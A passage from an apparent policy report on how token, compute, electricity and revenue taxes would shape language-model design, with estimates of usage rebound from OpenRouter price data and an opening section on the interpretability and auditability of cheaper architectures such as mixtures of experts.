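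Written reasoning would make up much of what the tax covers. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices on his blog, reports that running a standard set of tests on Google's Gemini 4 Argon cost $2,407 at its launch price, including $815 for reasoning and $313 for answers. If both cost the same per token, about 72 per cent of the generated tokens were reasoning. A tax that counted only the text delivered to customers would exclude these tokens, as well as the rejected attempts of a provider that generates several answers and sells the best one.

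Developers could also change what counts as a token. If a new tokeniser covers the same text with 20 per cent fewer tokens, a flat tax on tokens falls by 20 per cent. This usually requires a larger vocabulary, which adds parameters to the model's input and output layers. Fewer tokens often mean less computation, but the tax would fall by 20 per cent even if the developer used the saved computation to run a larger model. The same text can take more tokens in some languages than in others, so a flat tax would cost speakers of those languages more.

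Economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin doubts that legislators can define a token, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). The choice of unit greatly affects the size of the tax. During his campaign for governor of California, Tom Steyer proposed a tax of a fraction of a cent on every unit of data that large AI companies process. If the unit were a token and the tax were a hundredth of a cent, it would come to $100 per million tokens, which is 200 times Cuban's maximum.

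A percentage tax, such as the 2 per cent in the House bill, removes most of these incentives. If a provider halves the number of tokens and doubles the price of each, the total value and the tax stay the same.

### Fifty cents per million at current prices

Willison's price lists show how unevenly a flat tax would fall on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The table uses a tax of 50 cents, the top of Cuban's range, and assumes that providers pass the whole tax on to customers.

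| Models | Output price per million tokens | Increase from the tax | Input price per million tokens | Increase from the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, Muse Ember | $0.50 | 100% | $0.10 | 500% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 | 5% | $2 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon from 1 December | $20 | 2.5% | $4 | 12.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | 1.25% | $8 | 6.25% |

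The tax doubles the output price of the cheapest models but barely affects the most expensive ones, which changes which model is cheaper for some tasks. Counting only output, a model at $0.50 currently costs less than one at $20 unless it needs more than 40 times as many tokens. With the tax, that threshold falls to 20.5 times. Users could therefore switch from a cheap model that reasons at great length to one with a much higher price per token.

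A flat tax per token gives companies no additional reason to send easy questions to cheap models, which undermines Cuban's claim about this practice, known as routing. Moving a million output tokens from a model priced at $40 per million to one priced at $0.50 saves $39.50 with or without the tax. If the cheap model needs more tokens for the same work, the tax makes the switch less attractive.

His claim about caching depends on which tokens the tax covers. Caching lets a provider reuse earlier work on the same text, which saves computation but doesn't reduce the number of tokens the model reads. The bill for testing Argon included $264 for cached input, or about 2.6 billion tokens at 10 cents per million. A tax of 50 cents per million on cached tokens would add about $1,320, more than half of the original bill, while a tax on generated tokens alone would add about $56. Caching would save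 tax only if the law exempted cached tokens or taxed them at a lower rate.

Cuban's claim about tokenisation is more plausible, since a flat tax on tokens does reward using fewer of them for the same text. But it gives providers no reason to move computation to a better region, because the number of tokens is the same wherever the chips are. If the aim is to relieve the power grid, a tax on electricity would do so more directly.

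### A tax on electricity

The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets a rate of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour consumed by a data centre. The tax also covers electricity that data centres generate themselves, according to BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers*, and operators share a refund if the state collects more than $600 million in a year. At the full rate, the tax would raise $600 million from 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours. If consumption reached 80 billion kilowatt-hours, the refund would reduce the average rate to 0.75 cents.

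Suppose a chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.5 kilowatts and rents for $2 an hour. The tax would be 1.65 cents an hour, or 0.8 per cent of the rent. If the price of the cheapest models in the table rose by the same percentage, a million output tokens would cost less than half a cent more. A change that small is unlikely to influence the choice between a dense model and a mixture of experts.

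A much higher electricity tax would encourage companies to use more efficient chips and lower precision, because both reduce the energy needed for each operation. Because the tax would also cover the power used to read memory, move data between chips and cool the chips, developers would have less reason to replace arithmetic with memory than under a FLOP tax. Faivre and Cen expect that a tax on energy or water could encourage more efficient training and inference. They also suggest a tax on reserved capacity, which would encourage companies to make their demand for power steadier rather than lower.

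The easiest response may be to compute somewhere else. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year would pay $9.6 million under Virginia's tax at the full rate, and nothing in a state with no such tax. A company can't easily move a finished building, but it can choose another state for the next one. It can also use its existing data centres elsewhere for training runs and other work that doesn't need a quick response. Companies couldn't avoid a federal tax by moving to another state, but they would still have a reason to go abroad, which Faivre and Cen see as a risk.

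Virginia also kept its sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). The state therefore taxes the electricity that chips use but exempts the chips from sales tax, which slightly favours replacing old chips with more efficient ones. The policy may soon change, since a state study of the exemption and of other ways to raise revenue is due in December 2026, according to the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators.

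Senators Wyden and Mark Warner want to end the rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of data-centre equipment from their taxable income in the year they buy it. This would have the opposite effect, making chips more expensive relative to power and giving companies more reason to keep old chips in use and run larger batches on them. The change would first affect profitable cloud companies, since a developer with no taxable profit gains nothing from an immediate deduction.

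### Revenue taxes and exemptions

A tax on revenue affects architecture least, because it takes the same percentage of sales whatever design produced them. A developer who cuts a dollar of compute keeps the whole dollar under a 3 per cent revenue tax, but saves $1.50 under a 50 per cent compute tax. The revenue tax may still reduce how much companies invest in AI, but it doesn't give them an additional reason to economise on compute.

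Wyden's tax on gross receipts would be similar if data-centre operators passed it on through higher rents. It would then leave the cheapest mix of arithmetic and memory unchanged, like any uniform percentage tax. But a developer that owns its data centres pays no rent, so it would have an advantage unless the law assigned a price to the computing it supplies to itself.

The House bill combines a 3 per cent tax on AI revenue with a 2 per cent tax on the value of tokens. If a company sells all its tokens, their value should about equal its AI revenue, so the revenue tax would yield more. The token tax would yield more only if a company's tokens were worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue. That could happen at Google, which uses one of its cheaper Gemini models for a free service and for AI features in its search engine. If the law valued free tokens at the list price of the model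 that produced them, such a company would have a reason to use a cheaper model for its free services.

Exemptions might affect design more than the tax rate does. Cuban would exempt models that run on people's own devices, which have little memory. At four bits per parameter, a dense model with 10 billion parameters needs 5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop, but a mixture of experts with 100 billion needs 50 gigabytes. The exemption would therefore favour small dense models, distillation and low precision, while a FLOP tax favours large sparse models. The effect could be strong for simple tasks because the flat tax would double the price of the cheapest hosted models, which local models can probably replace most easily.

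Cuban would also exempt open-source models. If the exemption covered models that a company runs for paying customers, the company could avoid the tax by publishing the models' parameters. That would make the models easier for outsiders to examine, whatever their architecture.

### The case for taxing tokens instead of FLOP

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should prioritise the study of token taxes. In their example, a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, using F FLOP. The provider then optimises the model so that the same tokens take F/2. The website replaces as much human work as before. A FLOP tax would fall by half, but they say a token tax would stay the same. They conclude that tokens are a more stable measure than FLOP of the economic value that AI displaces.

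That stability is useful if the government wants to replace lost taxes on labour. If it wants to reduce the use of computation, the falling FLOP tax is better, because the provider pays less when it uses less computation. A flat token tax isn't entirely stable either, since a provider could owe less for the same website by using tokens that each cover more text or by generating less written reasoning.

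The example also fits a flat tax better than the one Irwin and colleagues propose, which is a percentage of what the provider charges for tokens. If competition led the provider to halve its price along with its costs, the tax would halve too. OpenAI charges $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $50 for its predecessor, so a 10 per cent tax would have fallen from $5 to $4 per million without any change in the number of tokens. Irwin and colleagues expect their tax to encourage efficient tokenisation, but that incentive is also weak when the tax depends on the total price.

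The argument for a token tax based on location is more convincing. A company can avoid a tax on compute or electricity by moving its data centre, because the tax is charged where the chips are. Moving the chips doesn't avoid a token tax, which is charged where the customer is. A token tax would also raise revenue for countries with no large AI companies of their own.

Enforcement could be difficult. Irwin and colleagues want the companies that supply the computing to check token counts independently. If that fails, the authorities would charge a standard amount based on average use for that type of model, and as a last resort they would inspect the internals of the provider's system. Irwin and colleagues admit that researchers haven't yet solved the technical problems of the first two methods, so enforcement would currently require inspection. A provider could evade the tax by counting the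 same text with a more favourable tokenisation or by hiding reasoning tokens. The standard amount would also weaken the incentive to design models that use fewer tokens, because a developer whose model used fewer than average would pay no less.

Companies that run open models on their own chips are harder still to tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. These measures would probably miss small models on ordinary computers, so the tax might push some use towards them even without a formal exemption. Irwin and colleagues accept that FLOP taxes may be easier to audit, and are open to combining the two kinds of tax.

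### Objections and replies

In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), Albrecht objects that compute is an input to other products, such as new drugs and weather forecasts. He relies on a result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that governments should generally avoid taxing such inputs because this makes production less efficient. In an example from the earlier table, a developer who replaces 5,000 written tokens with 500 tokens and latent reasoning may use as many FLOP as before. The redesign would then reduce the tax on tokens without saving computation, so any money spent developing it would be wasted.

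One reply, proposed by Irwin and colleagues, is to exempt business use and tax only what consumers buy. Korinek's *Future tax policy* (2026) likewise distinguishes final AI services from investment in productive capital. Albrecht accepts the logic but says the result is an ordinary sales tax on AI services, not a compute tax. Such a tax would also give developers of business products, including many AI agents, little reason to change their designs.

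Another reply is that AI imposes costs on other people, such as residents whose electricity bills rise when data centres increase demand. In that case, a tax that leads to more efficient designs corrects a problem. But this argument is much stronger for a tax on electricity than for one on tokens, because token counts are a poor measure of power use. Albrecht responds that computing may also benefit people who don't pay for it, which would justify a subsidy, though he is generally sceptical of such arguments.

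He also warns that taxing data centres means taxing capital, which tends to reduce wages because workers end up with fewer tools. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel dispute this for a future with advanced AI and robots, according to TaxProf Blog. They argue that the standard reasoning assumes capital and labour need each other, which may stop being true if AI replaces workers instead of making them more productive. Albrecht thinks the assumption will hold until robots have completely taken over.

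Albrecht also objects that nobody can define taxable compute. A narrow definition would let companies relabel their work, and a broad one would cover video games and ordinary laptops. Salinas's bill avoids much of this problem by using electricity meters and exempting small data centres, but it would tax large data centres that have nothing to do with AI. Faivre and Cen point out that even a single company's use is hard to divide between AI and other purposes, since a search engine may produce data that the company later uses to train a model.

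In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, published by the Tax Policy Center, a research group, Gordon and Patel argue that these taxes cannot both greatly reduce the use of AI and raise a lot of money. They note that the revenue from a compute tax on training would shrink as training became more efficient, and that a token tax would fall on productive and wasteful uses alike. They would prefer to tax income from capital more heavily.

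The conflict matters less if the government has a single goal. Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to share gains and costs more fairly, and to pay for oversight. If the goal is to discourage harm, a shrinking tax base is a success. Paying for oversight would take far less money than replacing taxes on labour, and the critics are right that the sums are too small for the latter. Cuban's $10 billion would equal about 0.6 per cent of the $1.8 trillion that the US government expects to collect in payroll taxes in 2026.

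*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, by the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that a compute tax would slow productivity growth and send investment abroad. ITIF also doubts that the tax base is in danger. By its calculation, labour's share of national income would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year to reduce tax revenue, and no fall close to that size has happened in the past 73 years. This is a good argument against acting urgently, though past trends may be a poor guide if AI replaces workers in a new way. Even if tax revenue doesn't fall, it could grow too slowly to support displaced workers. The warning about investment moving abroad applies to taxes on data centres, but much less to a tax based on where customers are.

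Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, replied to Cuban that companies already have enough economic reason to be efficient. Google's pricing and advertising give some support to this view. It charges the same per token for two Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon, and advertises that Argon uses fewer tokens per turn. A tax could strengthen such incentives, but Virginia's is too small to add much. A flat token tax would add a great deal for the cheapest models, but it would reward writing fewer tokens, which may not save any computation.

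## How much does usage grow when AI gets cheaper?

A design that halves the computation for each token halves total computation only if people keep using the same number of tokens. Usually some of the saving reaches customers as a lower price, and they use more. This extra use cancels part of the saving, and economists call that part the rebound. Its size depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Only a few measurements of this response exist for language models, and the main ones come from a single marketplace.

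### Direct and indirect rebound

Direct rebound is extra use of the product that became cheaper, and it is the only kind of rebound that token sales can show. If tokens cost half as much, a company whose model drafts replies to customers might have the model check every draft as well. Indirect rebound occurs when the company spends its savings on something else that takes computation or energy, such as generating videos or flying staff to a conference.

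A rebound above 100 per cent, called backfire or the Jevons paradox, means total use rises. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) recounts Jevons's 1865 observation that more efficient coal engines had not reduced total coal consumption, because they made coal attractive for new purposes. The paper gives two conditions for direct rebound, an improvement in efficiency and demand that responds to price.

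The usual measure of that response is the price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose a new design divides the compute per token by k, the price falls in the same proportion, and the elasticity e is the same at every price. Then:

Tokens used = kᵉ × the old number

Total compute = kᵉ⁻¹ × the old amount

The table applies this to a design that halves the compute per token, starting from 100 units of each.

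| Elasticity | Tokens | Total compute | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 | 41% |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 | 183% |

If the compute and price per token both halve and the elasticity of demand is exactly one, customers spend the same amount as before and get twice as many tokens, so total compute doesn't change.

The price doesn't always fall in proportion to compute. If computation makes up 60 per cent of the price, halving the computation per token lowers the price by only 30 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5, token use rises by 71 per cent, but total compute still falls by 15 per cent. Total compute would rise, an outcome known as backfire, only with an elasticity above 1.9. When a provider cuts its price without improving efficiency, any growth in usage raises total compute, because each additional token needs as much computation as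 before.

Developers can also use up a saving before it reaches customers. DeepSeek used part of what V4 saved on long texts to run a larger model. This kind of rebound doesn't appear in token counts.

### Estimates from OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models through one interface. It is unusually useful to economists because it publishes prices and token counts, but its customers are disproportionately programmers and start-ups.

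The most careful estimate comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which compares companies that run the same openly released model at different prices. Comparing prices and usage across different models would be misleading, because better models both cost more and attract more users. The estimated elasticity is 0.55 when differences between models are ignored, 1.08 when comparisons are made only within models, and 1.11 after further adjustments for lasting differences between providers and for each model's daily popularity.

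They interpret the estimated elasticity of 1.11 for a single provider as evidence against a Jevons effect across the whole market in the short run. A customer who switches to a cheaper provider adds to that provider's sales but not to the market total, so the elasticity for the market must be well below 1.11. The standard error is 0.22 and the 95 per cent range is roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so the data don't establish whether the elasticity is above one even for a single provider. Part of the measured response also comes from OpenRouter's own software, which sends requests to cheaper providers unless the customer chooses one.

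When providers offer the same model, price affects each provider's usage surprisingly little. A provider that charges 10 per cent less sells only about 11 per cent more tokens, although customers could switch with little effort. Differences in speed and reliability may explain some of this. The rest may be because customers are slow to switch, in which case estimates based on day-to-day price changes would understate the effect over a year.

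Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis called these elasticities preliminary in their 2025 working paper, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They later published a version in an economics journal, and none of the four main findings in its abstract is an elasticity or a claim about the Jevons paradox. This is a reason not to treat 1.1 as a settled figure, though it isn't a retraction.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, finds a much lower elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. Across different models, a price 10 per cent lower is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. This comparison does not separate the effect of price from that of quality, a problem Demirer and colleagues tried to avoid. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet customers used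 it about one and a half times as much, presumably because it was better at their work. The elasticity is therefore weak evidence of how much use would grow if Anthropic halved Sonnet's price.

Aubakirova and colleagues nevertheless see some evidence of a Jevons effect in cheap, capable models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which developers built into many products. They say they didn't formally analyse the paradox or its causes. A cheap model's popularity doesn't prove the effect, since some of its tokens would otherwise have gone to other models, and a small model may use much less computation per token.

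In a student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) finds an elasticity of 0.78 if the whole market is assumed to be twice OpenRouter's sales, and 1.10 if it is assumed to be one and a half times. Prices of individual models hardly changed during his 27 weeks of data, so he grouped each company's models into categories such as "flagship" and "value" and used the average price that customers paid within each category.

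His coefficients also imply that, under his main assumption, a one per cent price cut for every model on OpenRouter would raise total use by only about 0.1 per cent. That estimate depends heavily on the mathematical form of his model, because his method deliberately removes anything that affects all products in the same week. It does show how much the two kinds of elasticity can differ.

### The discounts of July and August 2026

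Larger price changes show the effect on usage more clearly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had some last summer. The models came in three sizes: Sol, the most capable; Terra, in the middle; and Luna, the cheapest. OpenRouter customers could buy Terra and Luna at half price from 27 July to 14 August, according to the company's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. On 30 July, OpenAI also cut its own list prices by 20 per cent for Terra and 80 per cent for Luna, according to *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). Together, the cuts lowered prices on OpenRouter by 60 per cent for Terra and 90 per cent for Luna. Luna's output price fell from $6 per million tokens at launch, by Willison's record, to 60 cents.

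Daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold compared with the 19 days before the discounts, and use of Luna rose 13.8-fold. Sol, which stayed at full price, rose only 1.11-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the increase in tokens by the logarithm of the fall in price gives the elasticities:

Terra: ln 5.6 / ln 2.5 ≈ 1.9

Luna: ln 13.8 / ln 10 ≈ 1.1

Removing the growth that Sol also had lowers Terra's figure to 1.8 and barely changes Luna's. Treating the discount in the first three days as only 50 per cent instead raises Terra's figure to about 2.0 and Luna's to about 1.3. Both figures are above one either way, and total customer spending rose to about 2.2 times its earlier level on Terra and 1.4 times on Luna.

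These elasticities are for two models on one marketplace, OpenRouter, and several things inflate them. The half-price offer applied to purchases through OpenRouter, so companies that had been buying directly from OpenAI had a reason to move existing work there. Customers who knew the offer was temporary could bring forward jobs that weren't urgent. Many customers also came from competitors. Terra and Luna's share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent, and roughly three quarters of that gain was at the expense of other laboratories.

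Changes in share don't measure how many of the tokens were new, though, because shares always add up to 100 per cent. OpenRouter reports that volume also rose slightly for most other developers' models, but not for Anthropic's. OpenAI's tokens nearly doubled while its share rose about 1.75-fold, so a rough estimate is that the whole marketplace grew by no more than about 15 per cent. Lisk's data show weekly tokens tripling in half a year, and at that rate the marketplace would have grown by 12 per cent between the two periods without any discount. The growth rate may have changed since his data ended in February, but there is little sign of a surge in total use.

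When the half-price offer ended, the prices of Terra and Luna doubled, yet over the next six days customers used 1.38 times as many tokens per day on the two models as during the offer. This is hard to fit to any elasticity. Only 32 per cent of the customers who had tried the models during the discount used them in those six days, so fewer, heavier users must account for the increase. Some may have built Luna or Terra into a product during the offer and then gained users of their own. If so, a temporary discount can have a lasting effect, and the same data would show both a strong response to a lower price and no response to a higher one.

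The price cuts were also larger than the efficiency gains that OpenAI has quantified. OpenAI says that better software cut the cost of serving the model by 20 per cent, and that further experiments raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15 per cent. Together these would lower the cost per token by about 30 per cent, whereas Luna's list price fell by 80 per cent. Other improvements may account for the rest, but so may competition. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes pressure from cheaper Chinese models. If the computation per token fell by only 30 per cent, the total computation for Luna on OpenRouter rose almost tenfold during the discount.

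### From one model to the whole market

The elasticity for a single model is higher than for the market because a model that alone becomes cheaper also takes sales from its rivals. Suppose ten similar models each sell 100 tokens a day. If one becomes 10 per cent cheaper, it sells 11 more tokens, 8 of which would otherwise have gone to its rivals, so its own elasticity is 1.1. If all ten become 10 per cent cheaper, none takes sales from the others. Each gains only the 3 tokens that are new usage, so the market's elasticity is 0.3.

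When an efficient design spreads to every developer, as mixtures of experts have among open models, the effect on total compute depends on the market figure. No study has measured that figure directly, which would require a price change that affects all models at once for a reason unrelated to demand. A broad tax might be one of the few events to cause such a change.

New releases give some indirect evidence. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that use of its predecessor fell almost exactly as much as use of the new model rose. No such fall followed the release of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not especially capable, and total use seemed to grow with it. This suggests that cheap models create some new demand. But total tokens on OpenRouter rarely departed from their general upward trend when a major model came out, and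 a graph of usage before and after a release can't rule out other causes.

### Tokens per task and the long run

Companies need time to find new uses for a cheaper input because they may have to redesign a product, get approval and train staff. They don't do these things in response to a one-day change in price. For this reason, Demirer and colleagues accept that Jevons effects could still appear over longer periods.

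*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses a theoretical model to separate the long-run response into two parts. When tokens become cheaper, companies carry out more tasks and use more tokens for each one, for example by letting an agent reason longer, read more background material or check its work. The elasticities of these two responses add together. If a one per cent lower price leads to 0.6 per cent more tasks and 0.7 per cent more tokens per task, total use rises by about 1.3 per cent, which more than offsets the efficiency gain even though neither elasticity is above one.

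Zhang and Zhang conclude that the demand for compute is "super-elastic", but they prove only that total spending rises if companies adopt more elaborate agents readily enough when prices fall. They illustrate the result with a simulation that assumes an elasticity of demand between competing models of 2.5, and any elasticity the simulation produces depends on assumptions like this one. Their contribution is to show that researchers should measure how the number of tokens used per task changes with price.

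There is good evidence that a single task can use many tokens, but much less evidence about why. In Willison's test of Gemini 4 Argon, roughly 72 per cent of the generated tokens were probably reasoning. A lower price per token makes the extra tokens affordable, but companies adopted reasoning mainly because it improves results, and they might have paid for it at the old price too.

Wiesner and colleagues argue that reasoning models remove the natural limit on demand. People can watch only so many hours of video, but a reasoning model can keep improving its answer as long as someone pays for more computation. They think deeper reasoning and wider use would absorb even a tenfold improvement in hardware efficiency and a thousandfold one in software. They did not measure this effect, and buying patterns on OpenRouter only partly support their argument. Demirer and colleagues found that 90 per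 cent of tokens came from models clearly less capable than the best available. Translation customers used some of the least capable models and paid an average of 17 cents per million input tokens. For simple tasks, people evidently stop paying for more capability once a model is good enough, while programmers use models much closer to the frontier.

### Growth in use, spending and electricity

Nearly every measure of total usage is rising. Weekly tokens on OpenRouter grew from 3.2 trillion in August 2025 to 9.9 trillion in February 2026, according to Lisk. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that companies' spending on access to generative models had reached $8.4 billion by the middle of 2025, up from $3.5 billion when the year began. Data centres of all kinds used an estimated 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025, an increase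 of 17 per cent.

Over the same years, prices for a given level of capability fell sharply. Demirer and colleagues report that matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, became about a thousand times cheaper in two years. But the average price that customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, because they kept moving to better models. Much of the growth in tokens therefore happened without a fall in the average price per token, which makes it harder to attribute that growth to lower prices.

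Measuring rebound requires a comparison with what would have happened without the efficiency gain, which total energy use and token counts don't show. Suppose a new design halves the energy per token while the number of tokens quadruples, so that energy use doubles. If better models would have quadrupled demand at any price, there was no rebound, and energy use would have quadrupled without the new design. But the same totals would result if demand would have grown by only 41 per cent at the old price and the lower price accounted for the rest, with an elasticity of 1.5. In that case, energy use would have risen by only 41 per cent without the new design, so the design increased it.

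Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, count rebound among the mechanisms that amplify AI's environmental harm. They note that Google's emissions were 51 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite its efficiency gains. A large rebound could explain the increase, but so could ordinary growth in Google's customer base.

Wiesner and colleagues report that computation in data centres grew by 550 per cent between 2010 and 2018 while electricity use grew by only about 6 per cent, so electricity per unit of computation must have fallen by about 84 per cent. Some of the growth in computation was probably a response to its lower cost, but some came from inventions such as smartphones, which would have increased demand anyway. Wiesner and colleagues expect the next decade to be different because hardware efficiency is getting harder to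 improve. If they are right, electricity use will follow computation more closely, however much usage responds to cost.

### How elastic demand changes the design

The cost-minimisation model in the second section treated usage as fixed. Letting usage respond to price changes some of its conclusions considerably.

In that model, the balance between parameters and training data depends on qT/(3pD), where p and q are the prices of a training and an inference FLOP, T is the number of tokens the model processes in use and D the number it is trained on. This is the same as the ratio of spending on inference to spending on training, 2qNT to 6pND, where N is the number of parameters. Now suppose providers charge a constant percentage above the cost of running the model. The price of a token is then proportional to qN, and with an elasticity of e:

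Inference spending = 2qNT, which is proportional to (qN)¹⁻ᵉ

At an elasticity of one, the exponent is zero. A tax on inference raises the cost of each token and reduces the number of tokens by an offsetting amount, so inference spending stays the same, as do the developer's reasons for choosing one model size over another. The tax reduces computation because people use the model less, and the design doesn't change.

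The table repeats the worked example from that section, with the same quality target and a 50 per cent tax on inference that every provider pays and passes on to customers.

| Case | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens in use (trillions) | Total compute (10²² FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 7.2 | 2.06 | 10.0 | 23.2 |
| Tax, elasticity 0 | 6.6 | 2.59 | 10.0 | 23.4 |
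| Tax, elasticity 0.5 | 6.8 | 2.33 | 8.4 | 21.0 |
| Tax, elasticity 1 | 7.2 | 2.06 | 6.7 | 18.4 |
| Tax, elasticity 1.5 | 7.6 | 1.75 | 4.9 | 15.6 |

If the price elasticity of usage is one, the tax reduces computation by 21 per cent and does not change the model's design. If the elasticity is above one, the tax favours a larger model trained on less text, because usage falls so much that the developer has less reason to make inference cheap.

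A tax on all compute also stops being neutral when usage responds to price. At an elasticity of one, the tax raises the cost of training but leaves inference spending unchanged, so it affects design in the same way as a tax on training alone. A 50 per cent tax increases the size of the best model in the worked case from 7.2 to 8.0 billion parameters and reduces its training text by about a quarter.

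The right elasticity for the formula depends on who faces the change in cost. If a tax affects all providers, the market elasticity applies, and it is probably below one in the short run. In that case the first rows of the table are more realistic, and an inference tax would favour slightly smaller models. If a single developer finds a cheaper design, its own elasticity applies. With Terra's figure of 1.9, halving the cost and price per token would increase a developer's sales revenue by almost 90 per cent, mostly by taking sales from rivals. Each developer therefore has a strong incentive to find efficient designs, even if total spending on tokens fell as they became cheaper.

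OpenAI's summer prices suggest that real mark-ups aren't constant, and a provider that absorbs part of a tax would weaken all these effects. The calculation also leaves out changes in quality. Customers might respond to a tax by moving to a less capable model, which would affect design in a way that token elasticities don't measure.

### Efficiency standards, taxes and caps

Governments that want to limit computation or energy use can require efficient designs, tax computation or cap it, and rebound affects each policy differently. The table shows a hypothetical case in which a new design halves the compute per token and the pre-tax price per token falls in proportion. Total compute starts at 100.

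| Elasticity | Efficiency standard alone | Standard and 50% compute tax | Standard and cap at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 | 58 | 71 |
| 1 | 100 | 67 | 75 |
| 1.5 | 141 | 77 | 75 |

An efficiency standard has the least certain effect, since it does nothing to stop prices from falling. At an elasticity of 1.5, a government that required the new design would increase total computation by 41 per cent. Computation would grow less if the required design were more expensive in other ways, such as needing more memory, because the price would then fall less. But developers already have good reason to adopt efficient designs that save them money, so a standard might change little unless it required designs that don't save them money.

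A tax limits rebound by keeping the price up. A tax of 100 per cent would cancel the new design's effect on the price, so people would use as many tokens as before and total compute would fall by the full 50 per cent. If designs keep improving, the tax has to keep rising to have the same effect. Setting it also requires an estimate of the elasticity. A levy that doubled the price of the cheapest models, as Cuban's could, would reduce their use by about 19 per cent if the elasticity were 0.3, and by more than half if it were 1.1. Some users would also switch to models that the levy affects less, so use of the cheap models might fall much more than total use.

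A cap fixes the total whatever the elasticity is. Efficient designs then let people do more within the limit, and rebound affects only how scarce the permitted computation is. A cap also strengthens the incentive for efficient design as demand grows, whereas a fixed tax rate keeps the incentive the same for each unit of computation. Wiesner and colleagues favour caps and taxes for these reasons, including limits on the energy available to data centres and "compute budgets" for people and institutions. Both measures would need reliable data on energy use.

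However, the cap must apply to total use. MIRI and others have proposed limits on the size of each training run, but these don't restrict the number of smaller runs or the growth of inference. A national cap, like a national tax, could also move computation abroad. And a cap set too high has no effect, as in the first row of the table.

Wiesner and colleagues go further and suggest restricting computation-heavy reasoning for uses of limited social value, such as planning holidays. That would require officials to judge millions of uses. It also treats rebound as waste, although people pay for the additional tokens because they find them useful. Rebound is harmful only to the extent that the computation harms others, for instance through emissions or higher electricity bills. A tax equal to that harm would discourage uses whose benefits are smaller than the harm and allow the rest, even if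 total computation rose.

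## Are cheaper designs harder to interpret and audit?

If taxes, thresholds or chip shortages push developers towards cheaper designs, the resulting models may be harder to interpret or audit. Interpreting a model means working out from its internal numbers how it arrives at its outputs. Auditing here means testing the system that users actually reach. Mixtures of experts, the most widespread money-saving architecture, may be easier to interpret than dense models in some respects. Auditors have more trouble with the ways providers save money when they run a model, because these can leave auditors unsure which model produced the responses they are testing.

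### What an analyst tries to read

Much interpretability research starts with neurons, the intermediate numbers that a feed-forward layer computes. Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, which makes it harder to tell which concepts a model is using than if each neuron responded to only one, such as a closing bracket. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons and using each neuron for several concepts.

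The common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that an analyst trains to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a very long list. These features are often easier to label than neurons, but a list of features doesn't explain how one leads to another. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, describes "interference weights", connections that are useless or harmful to the model and arise because its features share limited space. An analyst who finds a strong connection between two features therefore can't assume it matters.

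It is still unclear how hard ordinary dense models are to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as autoencoder features do. If that holds generally, dense models are easier to interpret than many researchers assumed, and designs built for interpretability have less of an advantage.

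### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many small networks instead of one, and the analyst also has to explain how the router chooses among them. But each expert handles only some of the tokens, so it may have fewer concepts to represent. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) found that, in toy models, neurons matched single concepts more closely when a smaller share of the experts was in use.

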